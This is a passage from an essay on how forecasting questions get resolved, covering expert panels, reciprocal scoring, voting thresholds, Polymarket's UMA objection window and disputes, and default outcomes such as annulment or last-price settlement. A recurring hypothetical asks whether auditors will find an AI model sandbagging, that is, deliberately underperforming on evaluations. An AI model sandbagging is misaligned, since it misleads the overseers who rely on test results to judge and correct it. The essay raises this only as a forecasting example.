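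The vote could come well before or well after the event. Nobody is likely to have tested a system against professionals in every desk job, so panellists would have to rely on general impressions and whatever studies existed. Some may vote Yes after an impressive product launch, while others may wait because no one has tested the system on an actuary's work. The panel will also change. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, but by only 4% between the second and the third. At launch the institute planned to run the surveys through 2028, two years before the vote on the 2030 scenarios. The first respondents were 37 on average, so people not yet recruited would decide any vote late in the century, and today's forecasters have to allow for their opinions too.

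These distinctions matter for safety forecasts because other estimates can depend on the same kind of judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, respondents estimated many risks assuming particular AI progress scenarios. A forecast that assumes rapid progress can be scored only if progress was rapid, and somebody has to decide whether it was.

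### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring resembles intersubjective resolution, and Karger helped to develop both, but it works differently. LEAP's 2030 question depends on what people say after the events, when they can look back at the evidence. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict other forecasters' predictions, and the organisers can compare the two the next day. Nobody ever rules on what happened. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, therefore classes the method as a group version of "output agreement", in which people earn a reward for giving the same answer as someone else. (*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also covers several relatives of the method.)

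In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing people with strong forecasting records into two independent teams and having each person predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If you expect the other team to research a question well, your best guess at their median forecast is the answer you would reach by researching the question well yourself. This lets the organisers ask questions that will never resolve, such as how many COVID-19 deaths a policy would have prevented.

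A panel may agree on a lazy answer. Suppose three forecasters have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If each expects the others to give one of these answers, none gains by giving a different one. Karger and colleagues show that this problem goes away if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the serious modelling and that everyone who does it would arrive at the same number. The other two can then match that participant's number only by doing the modelling as well.

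A forecaster may also know something that the other team doesn't. If each of that team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so she can safely use it. She is less safe if the article is in a language that none of them reads. Friends on opposite teams could also collude, which the organisers hope to prevent by keeping the teams anonymous.

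Shared bias is a harder problem. The mathematical model behind the method assumes that each forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about matching the others, and receives a private signal that is correct on average. Under that assumption, predicting the others and predicting the truth lead to the same answer. But suppose a forecaster believes the right answer is 10% and that everyone else will say 30%. If matching the others matters three times as much to her as being right, her best report is (10% + 3 × 30%) / 4, or 25%, so the reward moves her most of the way to an answer she thinks is wrong.

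In the method's main test, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups in June 2021. Everyone forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win bonuses for accuracy under an ordinary Brier-type score, another for coming close to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third only by lottery. The researchers measured each person's errors relative to the lottery group's average, so lower is better. The median was −0.53 for the ordinary score, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the first two was well within chance. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the ordinary score (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the lottery group.

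This is good evidence that people who have to predict skilled forecasters' answers will make an honest effort to predict the world. It also supports the institute's view that incentives matter, since the people who earned nothing for accuracy did worst. But an oil price at the end of the month is a fact that everyone is trying to estimate in the same way. The experiment included no terms like "deliberately" or "general intelligence", where the superforecasters' own answer might rest on a convention they happen to share.

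Researchers also use people's skill at predicting others as an early sign of their skill at predicting events. This would save a lot of time, because it takes around 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest applying such measures to long-range scenarios and even to how insightful an explanation is.

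In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and predicted one another's estimates. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others best put extinction at 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted others worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. That may be so, but people with common views can also predict others more easily because they can start from their own view. The result can't distinguish between these explanations.

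### How many should have to agree?

Anyone who resolves a question by panel vote has to choose an agreement threshold, the share of the panel that must agree before it can declare an outcome. The threshold determines which mistakes the panel will make. The 2019 council was to decide by simple majority, as LEAP will on AGI. Other panels could require two-thirds or unanimity.

Suppose nine people have to decide whether an event happened. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is wrong only if five or more of them are wrong:

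P(majority wrong) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.02

If nine people are each wrong one time in five, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about one time in fifty. This is the main attraction of a panel over a single expert.

A panel could instead need seven votes to declare Yes, with the question otherwise resolving No. If the event didn't happen, the panel would wrongly declare Yes only if at least seven members were wrong, which has about a 0.03% chance. If the event did happen, the panel would miss it whenever three or more members voted No, which has about a 26% chance. Compared with majority rule, this makes a false Yes some 60 times rarer and a false No 13 times more common. A developer whose model the panel might accuse of sandbagging would prefer the seven-vote rule, but someone who wants early warning of sandbagging shouldn't, since it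 would miss about a quarter of the true cases. The rule also lowers the best forecast for a given belief. A forecaster who thinks the event is 23% likely should give about 24% under the majority rule and 17% under the seven-vote rule.

All of this depends on the mistakes being independent, which they won't be if the members share a background, read the same briefing or rely on the same flawed test. Suppose the whole panel misreads the evidence in the same way and votes wrongly 10% of the time, and its members err independently as before the rest of the time. The majority is then wrong 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or about 12%, of the time. Recruiting more people barely helps. A panel of a hundred would almost never be wrong through independent mistakes, but it would still be wrong 10% of the time because of the shared one. A higher threshold doesn't help either, because people who have all misread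 the evidence vote together. If they all wrongly conclude that an event happened, the chance of a false Yes under the seven-vote rule rises from 0.03% to about 10%.

A unanimous vote is hard for outsiders to interpret. The evidence may have been overwhelming, or nine people trained in the same few laboratories may have made the same assumption.

It is also unclear what being right 80% of the time would mean for some of these judgements. Whether a model's score jumped after extra training is a question of fact, and members' votes are evidence about it. But when members vote on whether training data can count as telling a model to do something, they are choosing a meaning, so more votes make the choice more representative of the profession without making it more accurate.

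When the voters are also the forecasters, as they are at LEAP, they can vote to improve their own scores. Someone who predicted that many panellists would choose "rapid" scores better if she chooses it herself. With 339 voters, she has little reason to vote dishonestly, because one vote moves the share by only 0.3 percentage points. On a panel of nine, one vote moves it by 11 points and may decide the outcome.

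### Questions that resolve themselves

Metaculus has tried using its whole crowd as the panel, in a few "self-resolving" questions that resolve according to the forecasts themselves. A later post on Metaculus proposed a more careful scheme for propositions whose truth people dispute at first, but on which nearly all reasonable people are likely to agree eventually. These propositions are also hard to turn into ordinary questions.

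Forecasters would first enter their probabilities without seeing the community's combined forecast, so they couldn't copy it. They would then see it during a convergence period and could update. If the combined forecast had reached 98% or more by the end, the question would resolve as true, and if it had fallen to 2% or less, as false. Anything in between would go to a panel of three people whose identities forecasters couldn't predict. The panel's answer would settle the question if it was unanimous, and otherwise the question would resolve as ambiguous. A random 10% or so of the questions on which forecasters had converged would also go to the panel.

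The random referrals are there because forecasters can make each other more certain without any new evidence. Once they can see that the combined forecast is 90%, each may expect the others to push it higher and move to 98%. Suppose the crowd has reached 98% on a false proposition, and each of the three panellists is independently right 80% of the time. A forecaster who is sure the proposition is false knows there is still a 90% chance that it will resolve as true without going to the panel. If it does go to the panel, there is a 51.2% chance of a unanimous verdict of false and a 0.8% chance of a unanimous verdict of true. Excluding ambiguous cases, which aren't scored, her best forecast that the proposition will resolve as true is about 95%.

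The scheme rewards her for reporting 95% on something she knows to be false, but 95% is still below the 98% that the crowd needs. If most forecasters share her doubts and do the same, the combined forecast falls below 98%, the question is certain to go to the panel, and their best forecast drops almost to zero. A small chance of an outside check can therefore break up a false consensus if there are enough doubters to move the combined forecast. It doesn't help a minority who happen to be right, because they will lose points if they say what they believe, and most of the time no panel will look at the question.

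The main drawback of the scheme is that requiring a unanimous panel leaves many questions unresolved. Three members who are each right 80% of the time all agree, rightly or wrongly, in only 52% of cases (0.8³ + 0.2³), so 48% of the questions that reach them end as ambiguous. When they do agree, they are wrong just 1.5% of the time. A simple majority of the same three would always reach a verdict but would be wrong about 10% of the time. Even if each member were right 95% of the time, the panel would fail to agree in 14% of cases, compared with the 8% of Metaculus questions that have been annulled. The panel would also receive the questions on which its members are most likely to disagree, since the hardest questions are the least likely to converge.

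### Do experts make the same mistakes?

A panel's value depends heavily on how correlated its members' errors are, and there is very little evidence on this. No published study appears to have measured how often experts on a resolution panel vote wrongly together. Such a study would be difficult to design for most questions that need a panel, because they have no agreed answer to compare the votes with.

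The closest evidence comes from forecasts. In a LEAP survey at the end of 2025, experts predicted how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had also found that both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, two of general knowledge or reading and one of mathematics.

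Something similar happened in the spring 2026 survey. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

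If these errors had been independent, overestimates and underestimates would have largely cancelled out and the medians would have been close. Instead, the medians were repeatedly too low for both experts and superforecasters, so much of the error was common to both groups. People can be wrong on average in the same direction even when they differ widely from one another. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the programming test by 2030. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

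Recruiting from several professions may not solve the problem either. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. An economist on a panel of computer scientists may reason differently and still make the same errors.

Forecasting errors differ from voting errors, however. All nine members of a panel might be surprised by a model's abilities and still read the final test report correctly. Their votes could be much less correlated than their forecasts if the evidence is public and detailed, or more correlated if they all rely on a single laboratory report or have learned to use a word like "deceptive" in the same loose way. The 10% in the calculation above is only an illustration until somebody gives several separate panels the same disputed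 cases and compares their verdicts. The true figure could be much higher or lower.

The sandbagging question shows how much this can matter to a forecaster. Suppose its writer had resolved it by a majority of nine named specialists, each voting once on the final answer. If each member decides the disputes over the evidence, the auditor and the training data independently and at even odds, each has a 1 in 8 chance of deciding all three in favour of Yes and so voting Yes. The chance that at least five vote Yes is about 1 in 400. If seven votes are required, the chance is about 1 in 73,000.

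If the nine always interpret the wording alike, they act as a single judge, and the chance of a Yes is one in eight under either rule. It is also one in eight if they decide independently but take a majority vote on each dispute. So a forecaster who knew every fact about the model and the audit could reasonably say 12.5% or 0.25%, depending on how alike she thought the panellists were and what they would vote on. The writer can specify in the criteria what the panel votes on. To estimate how alike the panellists are, forecasters would need to see how each of the nine had voted on earlier cases.

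## What do objection windows catch, and what do they miss?

A panel that votes on every question will spend much of its time on ones that anybody could settle from a newspaper. An objection window avoids most of this work. Somebody proposes a resolution, and it becomes final unless someone else challenges it within a fixed period. Judges only have to look at the challenged cases.

Polymarket has used an objection window since early 2022. It keeps the records on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, so outsiders can count the challenges. The system belongs to UMA, a cryptocurrency project overseen by the Risk Labs foundation. UMA calls it an optimistic oracle. An oracle supplies facts about the outside world to blockchain programs, and this one is optimistic because it accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it in time.

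Polymarket's staff used to resolve disputes. The company handed the job to UMA when it settled a case with a US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The change helped Polymarket argue that it was an offshore platform outside US rules. The Wall Street Journal reported this in May 2026, in an article that Mint republished as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*.

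### From proposal to vote

Under Polymarket's current instructions, a proposer selects the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, which she loses if she is wrong or too early. Everyone else then has two hours to object. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final and she gets her bond back with a reward, usually $5 according to a community handbook, Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*

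A challenger has to post a bond the same size as the proposer's. The first challenge leads to a new proposal rather than a ruling. If someone challenges that proposal too, the two sides argue on Discord, a chat platform, for 24 to 48 hours. Holders of UMA's digital tokens then vote over about 48 hours, and those with more tokens have more votes. An unchallenged question takes about two hours from proposal to resolution, and a disputed one takes four to six days.

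OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that checks blockchain code, audited contracts that UMA wrote for Polymarket's next system. Under these contracts, the first disputed proposal still goes to the token holders, but their decision settles only the abandoned round, and the market follows the latest replacement round. In principle, an unchallenged replacement proposal can decide the market even if the token holders later vote the other way on the original.

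Most Polymarket questions now accept proposed resolutions only from approved blockchain accounts, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, although Polymarket's instructions still describe proposing as open to anyone. Poettcker (2025), in *UMIP-189*, proposed a managed version of the oracle for Polymarket, and UMA began enforcing a list of approved proposers that September. The list grew from 40 accounts to 177 by November 2025. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* calls for at least five proposals in the past six months and a history of accuracy, and gives Risk Labs the final decision.

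How questions become final is also changing. In the contracts that OpenZeppelin audited, an authorised account must settle each proposal after its window closes, but the code sets no deadline for doing so. Polymarket began testing the rebuilt system in October 2026 and tentatively planned to use it for new markets from 2 November, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026).

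Anyone can still object, as UMA stressed when it introduced the list. If one of these steps has to stay open to strangers, objecting is the right one, because a bad proposal becomes the answer if nobody notices it, whereas a bad objection only delays the result by a few days.

### When is a challenge worth $750?

An older version of Polymarket's instructions explains how the bonds are divided. The winner of a dispute gets her own bond back plus half of the loser's. A challenger therefore gains $375 if she succeeds and loses $750 if she fails. If p is her chance of success, a challenge pays on average when

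375p > 750(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

The size of the bond does not affect this threshold. Someone with no shares in the market who thinks a proposal is 60% likely to fail can expect to lose money by objecting, whether the bond is $75 or $7,500. If the winner took the loser's whole bond, the threshold would drop to one half.

A challenge succeeds when the voters reject the proposal, even if they don't adopt its opposite. The challenger also collects if the voters find that the proposal came too early or, rarely, choose an even split.

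Most people who challenge a proposal probably do own shares, which makes a challenge worthwhile at a lower chance of success. Suppose a trader has N shares that will pay $1 each if her challenge succeeds and nothing if it fails. The threshold is then 750/(1,125 + N), or about 7% if she has 10,000 shares. This is useful because those with the most to lose will watch most closely, but the bond hardly deters a large trader from making a weak objection.

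A proposer with no shares risks $750 to earn $5, so if wrong proposals are always successfully challenged, she must be more than 99.3% sure of her answer to expect a profit. According to Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist*, the first approved addresses had been right 99.7% of the time over the previous three months, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. Under the same assumption, a proposer who is right 85.8% of the time would lose about $102 per proposal on average. Some of the unapproved proposers probably misunderstood the rules. Others may have been gambling, because a trader with 10,000 losing shares can expect to profit from a false proposal if it has more than about a 7% chance of being accepted.

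UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month after enforcement began. The comparison covers a short period and comes from the organisation that designed the change, but one would expect both to fall after the less accurate proposers were removed.

### One dispute per hundred proposals

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, a preprint by Nechepurenko (2026), has the fullest count. It reconstructs the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions from blockchain records up to the end of November 2025, and finds 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, about one dispute per hundred proposals. On one older version of Polymarket's contracts, 2.6% of first proposals in a round drew a challenge, compared with 0.26% on the version that used the managed oracle. The list of approved proposers may explain part of this tenfold difference,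 but the two versions were also used in different periods and perhaps for different kinds of question.

Replacement rounds were disputed much more often, with 253 of 1,477 (17%) drawing another dispute. In most of the others, starting again seems to have been enough. Depending on the contract version, the median wait for a new proposal after a reset was 5 to 48 minutes, while the median time from a second dispute to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days. The reset therefore deals quickly with slips, such as a proposal made before a match has finished, and leaves voters with a smaller set of persistent disagreements.

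None of this gives the share of questions that Polymarket resolved wrongly. Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, and people challenge half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The dispute rate is 1%, and another 1% of questions resolve wrongly without a challenge. Now suppose only 0.1% are wrong, and people challenge all of those and 0.9% of the right ones. The dispute rate is again 1%, but every wrong proposal is challenged.

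A mistake can go unchallenged if nobody is watching during the two-hour objection window, or if the people watching have too little at stake to risk a bond. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, written to explain how a market on an Astros-Dodgers baseball game had resolved wrongly, notes that the system relies on somebody being available to dispute an incorrect proposal. An obscure question about an AI audit may have nobody watching it, unlike a popular election market, which will have thousands of people.

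Comparing first proposals with final outcomes does not help either, because an unchallenged proposal becomes the final outcome whether or not it was true. On the managed version in November 2025, the two agreed in 99.9% of the settled cases that Nechepurenko could compare. For this reason, Nechepurenko declines to treat the figure as a measure of accuracy.

His data also show that one address made 45% of that month's proposals on the managed version, and five addresses made 71%. The month's 64 disputes came from 39 addresses. One person can control several addresses, so these figures don't count people. If the leading proposer misreads a common kind of question, it could repeat the mistake many times in a day, and the only protection would be challenges from a more scattered group.

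Counting disputes also understates their importance, because they occur in markets where people have traded a lot of money. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputed events in Polymarket's data up to October 2025, with total trading of $972 million, or about $1.7 million each. By the time of the Journal's article in May 2026, traders had disputed more than 1,150 bets that year, more than in all of 2025.

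### Clarifications before the window opens

Polymarket prevents some disputes by clarifying questions while people are trading. It can publish "additional context" as long as this doesn't change a question's fundamental intent, and token holders are supposed to take it into account. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications by market creators, on 1,350 questions. About 0.7% of questions had one, which is close to the dispute rate, so counting only disputes would miss much of the trouble that wording causes.

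Nechepurenko matched the clarifications to the rounds they concerned, which gave 1,711 pairs. In 83% of them, the clarification came after the oracle request opened and before the first proposal. Polymarket's newer contracts usually open that request when they create the market, so these clarifications reached proposers in time but could still have surprised people who had already bought shares. In another 6%, the clarification came after a reset and before the replacement proposal. In 51 pairs, or 3%, it came after the round had settled. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that these late clarifications changed any outcome.

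In June 2026 a clarification from Polymarket came close to deciding a dispute. Traders had bet more than $60 million on whether the software company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. It sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Traders disagreed about whether the sale only had to happen by the deadline or also had to be confirmed by then. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), traders challenged two successive proposals to resolve the market as No, which sent the question to a vote. Polymarket also published a clarification that the sale had not been confirmed within the market's timeframe. Yes shares fell below one cent before the vote ended.

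Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over resolutions. But by issuing a notice like this one, the company shows voters which reading it prefers when traders can no longer avoid the ambiguity. Issuing the same notice in the market's first week would have been ordinary good drafting.

### The suit and the ceasefire

The best-known dispute was over a 2025 market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June. The market drew more than $200 million in trading. As Wen and colleagues recount, he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others pointed out that he had no tie and the pieces didn't match. Traders proposed and challenged both Yes and No. The token holders eventually chose No, and traders who lost complained that a few large holders had imposed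 a subjective reading. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, rejected claims of manipulation.

The objection window succeeded in revealing that people disagreed. But everyone could see what Zelenskyy had worn, so a longer debate or a bigger bond would have produced no new facts. The voters had to choose a meaning for "suit", which the market's creator could have defined in May at no cost.

A year later, traders disagreed about whether a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. Garrick Wilhelm, a new user, had bet $567 that there would be no such ceasefire, and he lost when 87% of the voting tokens were cast for Yes. Voters may have agreed because the answer was fairly clear, or because they expected Yes to win and wanted to avoid the fine that UMA imposes on token holders who vote with the minority.

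The fine, which is meant to encourage careful voting, rewards voters for correctly guessing how others will vote. Suppose a voter is 80% sure that Yes is the right reading but thinks there is a 60% chance that most tokens will go to No. She should vote No if she only wants to avoid the fine. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, argues that such votes often work because the truth is the obvious answer for everyone to converge on. It adds that people may be afraid to vote for the truth if they see large holders backing another answer. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness, but its designers chose forecasters with strong records, whereas anyone can buy UMA tokens.

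### Voters who bet on the cases they judge

Token holders can vote on markets in which they own shares. The Journal compared blockchain records with Polymarket accounts and found that at least 60% of active UMA voters over the previous year were directly linked to a Polymarket account. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 had more than 65%, enough to pass a decision on their own.

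James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, replied that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket's spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts led to a UMA vote, and that UMA spread authority across the market instead of giving it to a single decision maker.

Fry is right that a financial stake doesn't prove a bad vote. The Journal's figure covers any dispute in which at least one voter had money on the outcome, however few tokens that voter held, and it doesn't show that those voters changed any result. Polymarket's reply is weaker. The 0.2% is how often voters are needed, which has no bearing on whether they vote impartially. Authority also isn't spread very widely if ten wallets usually hold a majority.

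UMA.rocks, a vote-pooling service, dismissed a voter known as "Scout" from its voting committee over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied. He later told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes while helping to decide them. He argued that voters with money at stake do real research, and that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Somebody does have to do the research, but a trader has a reason to find the truth only until she buys her shares. After that, she gains from a vote for her side, whether or not it is right.

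In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (July 2026), Vigna reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding what is true can be manipulated. Rahman and colleagues favour secret ballots and drawing voters from a subset of token holders, perhaps by expertise. They also favour a larger panel and higher bonds on each appeal, so that buying a verdict becomes more expensive the longer a dispute goes on. None of these measures would stop a voter from betting on the case, but each would make one voter's bet less likely to decide it.

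### A window for a forecast without money

Metaculus users can dispute a resolution for free, without posting a bond, though late complaints need stronger evidence. The administrators can reverse a mistake, which is easy because they only have to recalculate some scores. Polymarket has a good reason to make its resolutions final, since reversing one would mean recovering dollars that people had already withdrawn. This reason hardly applies to platforms that don't pay out money.

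Polymarket's rules would handle the sandbagging question badly. Suppose Yes again has a one in eight chance, this time in a vote of token holders. If somebody proposed Yes when the audit appeared, a stranger with no shares would have reason to challenge it, because she would succeed seven times in eight and gain $234 on average. If instead the deadline passed and somebody proposed No, a challenge would succeed only one time in eight, so no stranger would make one. It would be worthwhile only for a trader with more than 4,875 Yes shares, or 9,750 if she had to make both challenges herself. Without such a trader, the No would become final after two hours and nobody would examine the test records.

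A platform that wants people to raise weak but serious objections should make objecting easy and low-risk. It could let anyone object, including the developer and the audit firm, since they have evidence that nobody else has. It could require only a short written statement of which condition the resolver misjudged and what evidence shows it. If this attracted too many frivolous complaints, the platform could instead deduct points for a failed objection and award three times as many for a successful one. An objection would then be worth making if its chance of success were above 25%, compared with 67% under the half-bond rule.

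The objection window should open when the resolver publishes a draft decision with reasons and notifies the forecasters. If it opened when the audit appeared, it would close before anyone knew what to object to. Two hours is far too short. If 20 people in the world could spot an error in the draft, and each has a 5% chance of reading it on any given day, the chance that at least one of them reads it is about 8% within two hours and 95% within three days. They would then need time to get and check the test records, so a month seems reasonable, with one extension if the developer or the auditors are slow to release data. A second extension would let a developer delay an embarrassing Yes resolution by withholding its records.

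Deciding what should reopen a case after the window has closed is harder. A case should be reopened at any time if the resolver clearly misread the criteria, but not for a better argument about evidence everyone had already seen, because then every score would stay open to dispute. New facts are more difficult to handle. Suppose the question resolves Yes, and in 2029 the audit firm withdraws its report because a software fault had caused the low scores. The resolution was correct on the information available in 2027, and arguably still correct in 2029, because the question was whether an auditor would report sandbagging, and one had. Readers who used the forecast to learn about models would still want a correction. The criteria could require such corrections for, say, two years after resolution, with the original scores kept on record beside the revised ones.

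The person who wrote the draft resolution shouldn't also hear objections to it. A named desk could hear them, provided that its members haven't forecast the question. The desk could settle the meaning of "told" at the start, but the dispute over "consistent with" has to wait for a draft resolution because it depends on test records that exist only after the audit. The platform could therefore open one objection window for the criteria, before most people forecast, and another for the outcome.

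Silence would still be hard to interpret. If nobody objects to a draft No, the specialists may have agreed with it or never opened it. The platform can find out by asking a few of them to reply whether or not they object, and it can publish how many replied.

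## What should happen when the evidence does not settle the question?

A desk can read every test record, hear every objection and still not know whether a model underperformed on purpose. The question then resolves to its default outcome, the result that applies when the procedure ends without a finding. Forecasters have to allow for that result from the first day, so the choice of default affects what a forecast means even when the default is never used.

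### Four defaults in use

Many questions resolve No unless somebody shows that the answer is Yes. Unless its writer adds a different rule, the sandbagging question will also resolve No if auditors report nothing.

The rule can resolve a question to No even when the event certainly happened. In the Polymarket dispute over Strategy, the company had sold bitcoin before the deadline but disclosed the sale a day after it. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), No received 98.6% of the voting power. Galaxy Research, which follows the crypto industry, complained that the platform was about to rule against traders who had predicted correctly.

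Another forecasting site, GJ Open, might have counted the sale. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), it generally goes by when an event occurred, not when the media reported it. If an outcome is seriously disputed, its staff can consult outside specialists or void the question.

Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for unscored questions, Ambiguous and Annulled. A question resolves as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, because reports conflict or nobody has published the information. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or when one of the question's assumptions has failed. Before the change, Ambiguous covered both. The question about Facebook's news feed resolved as Ambiguous, but by the newer definitions it looks like a case for annulment, because its author had wrongly assumed that Facebook hadn't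 yet added the feature. A later example of annulment is Metaculus' *Will ChatGPT-like bots accurately describe their own reward mechanisms before 2025?*, which had 96 forecasters and a community forecast of 50%.

The sandbagging question could get either label. If the test records don't show whether the model was holding back, reality is unclear. If the records are conclusive and people still disagree about what "recognised" or "told" means, the wording is at fault. The scores are the same either way, but the next question writer can use the label to decide whether to look for better evidence or better wording.

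On Polymarket, voters in a dispute choose between No, Yes, "Unknown / 50-50" and "Too Early", as Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* explains. "Too Early" sends the question back for a new proposal, and voters can't choose it once the deadline has passed. "Unknown / 50-50" is final and pays 50 cents on every share. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* reserves it for cases where objective, verifiable information is missing. Voters aren't supposed to use it as a compromise between angry traders or to rescue a badly worded market. A market on whether the exchange Bybit would buy more than $1 billion of the cryptocurrency ether by the following Friday ended in a 50-50 split.

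Some contracts specify the split in advance. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* shows the terms for a June 2026 World Cup match between Uruguay and Cabo Verde, under which the contract would split 50–50 if the organisers cancelled the match without a replacement.

An exchange can also settle at a market price. Under Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, if the exchange can't determine the outcome, it may pay each side the contract's last traded price. If there is no such price, or Kalshi thinks it unfair, an Outcome Review Committee divides the money and nobody can appeal.

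Kalshi invoked this power in February 2026 over whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" in the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on stage and mouthed the words, but Kalshi couldn't tell whether she was singing. It paid 26 cents to holders of Yes and 74 cents to holders of No. CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) reports that one user who received $1,300 instead of $5,000 complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Polymarket resolved its market on the same appearance to Yes, according to the law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*.

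Kalshi's explanation fits Metaculus's definition of Ambiguous because it depended on not knowing what Cardi B did with her voice. The newsletter Event Horizon (2026) blamed poorly written rules, which would make the dispute a case for annulment. Even when both labels are defined, it can be hard to tell which one applies.

Kalshi also uses the last price when the facts are clear but it doesn't want to pay out on them. Its contract on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, would be out of office had an exception for death. When he died, the contract settled at 39.5%, the last price before his death, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*. PredictIt's terms had no such exception, and it resolved a similar question as Yes, Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. If Kalshi's traders understood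 the terms, 39.5% was their estimate of the chance that Khamenei would leave office, assuming he stayed alive. Many evidently thought they were trading on whether he would leave office for any reason, including death.

### One event, several correct forecasts

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, public evidence proves it 60% of the time and is otherwise unclear. If it doesn't happen, somebody wrongly declares that it did 2% of the time, the evidence clearly rules it out 80% of the time, and the remaining 18% of cases are unclear. In a thousand such questions, the average result would be:

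| | Declared Yes | Ruled out | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 180 | 0 | 120 | 300 |
| Event doesn't happen | 14 | 560 | 126 | 700 |
| Total | 194 | 560 | 246 | 1,000 |

If unclear cases default to No, 194 of the thousand questions resolve Yes, so the best forecast is 19.4%. If the platform annuls the 246 unclear cases, 754 questions remain, and the best forecast is 194/754, or about 25.7%. If the platform splits them evenly, each counts as half a Yes, and the best forecast is (194 + 123)/1,000, or 31.7%.

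Settlement at the last price takes one more step. A Yes share pays $1 in 19.4% of cases and its own last price in 24.6%. If that price is p and doesn't move before settlement, then

p = 0.194 + 0.246p, so p = 0.194/0.754 ≈ 0.257.

If an exchange settles an undecided question at the last traded price, the forecast is in theory the same as under annulment. In practice the price will move as evidence comes in, and once traders are sure that the exchange will use the last price, a share is worth whatever the last buyer paid. A trader with 100,000 Yes shares who bids the price up from 26 to 30 cents just before trading stops collects another $4,000, less the cost of the bidding. Kalshi's committee can refuse a price that looks rigged, but then a few people choose the payout.

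A forecaster who believes the event is 30% likely loses points by saying so. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for reporting f when the chance of a Yes resolution is p is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

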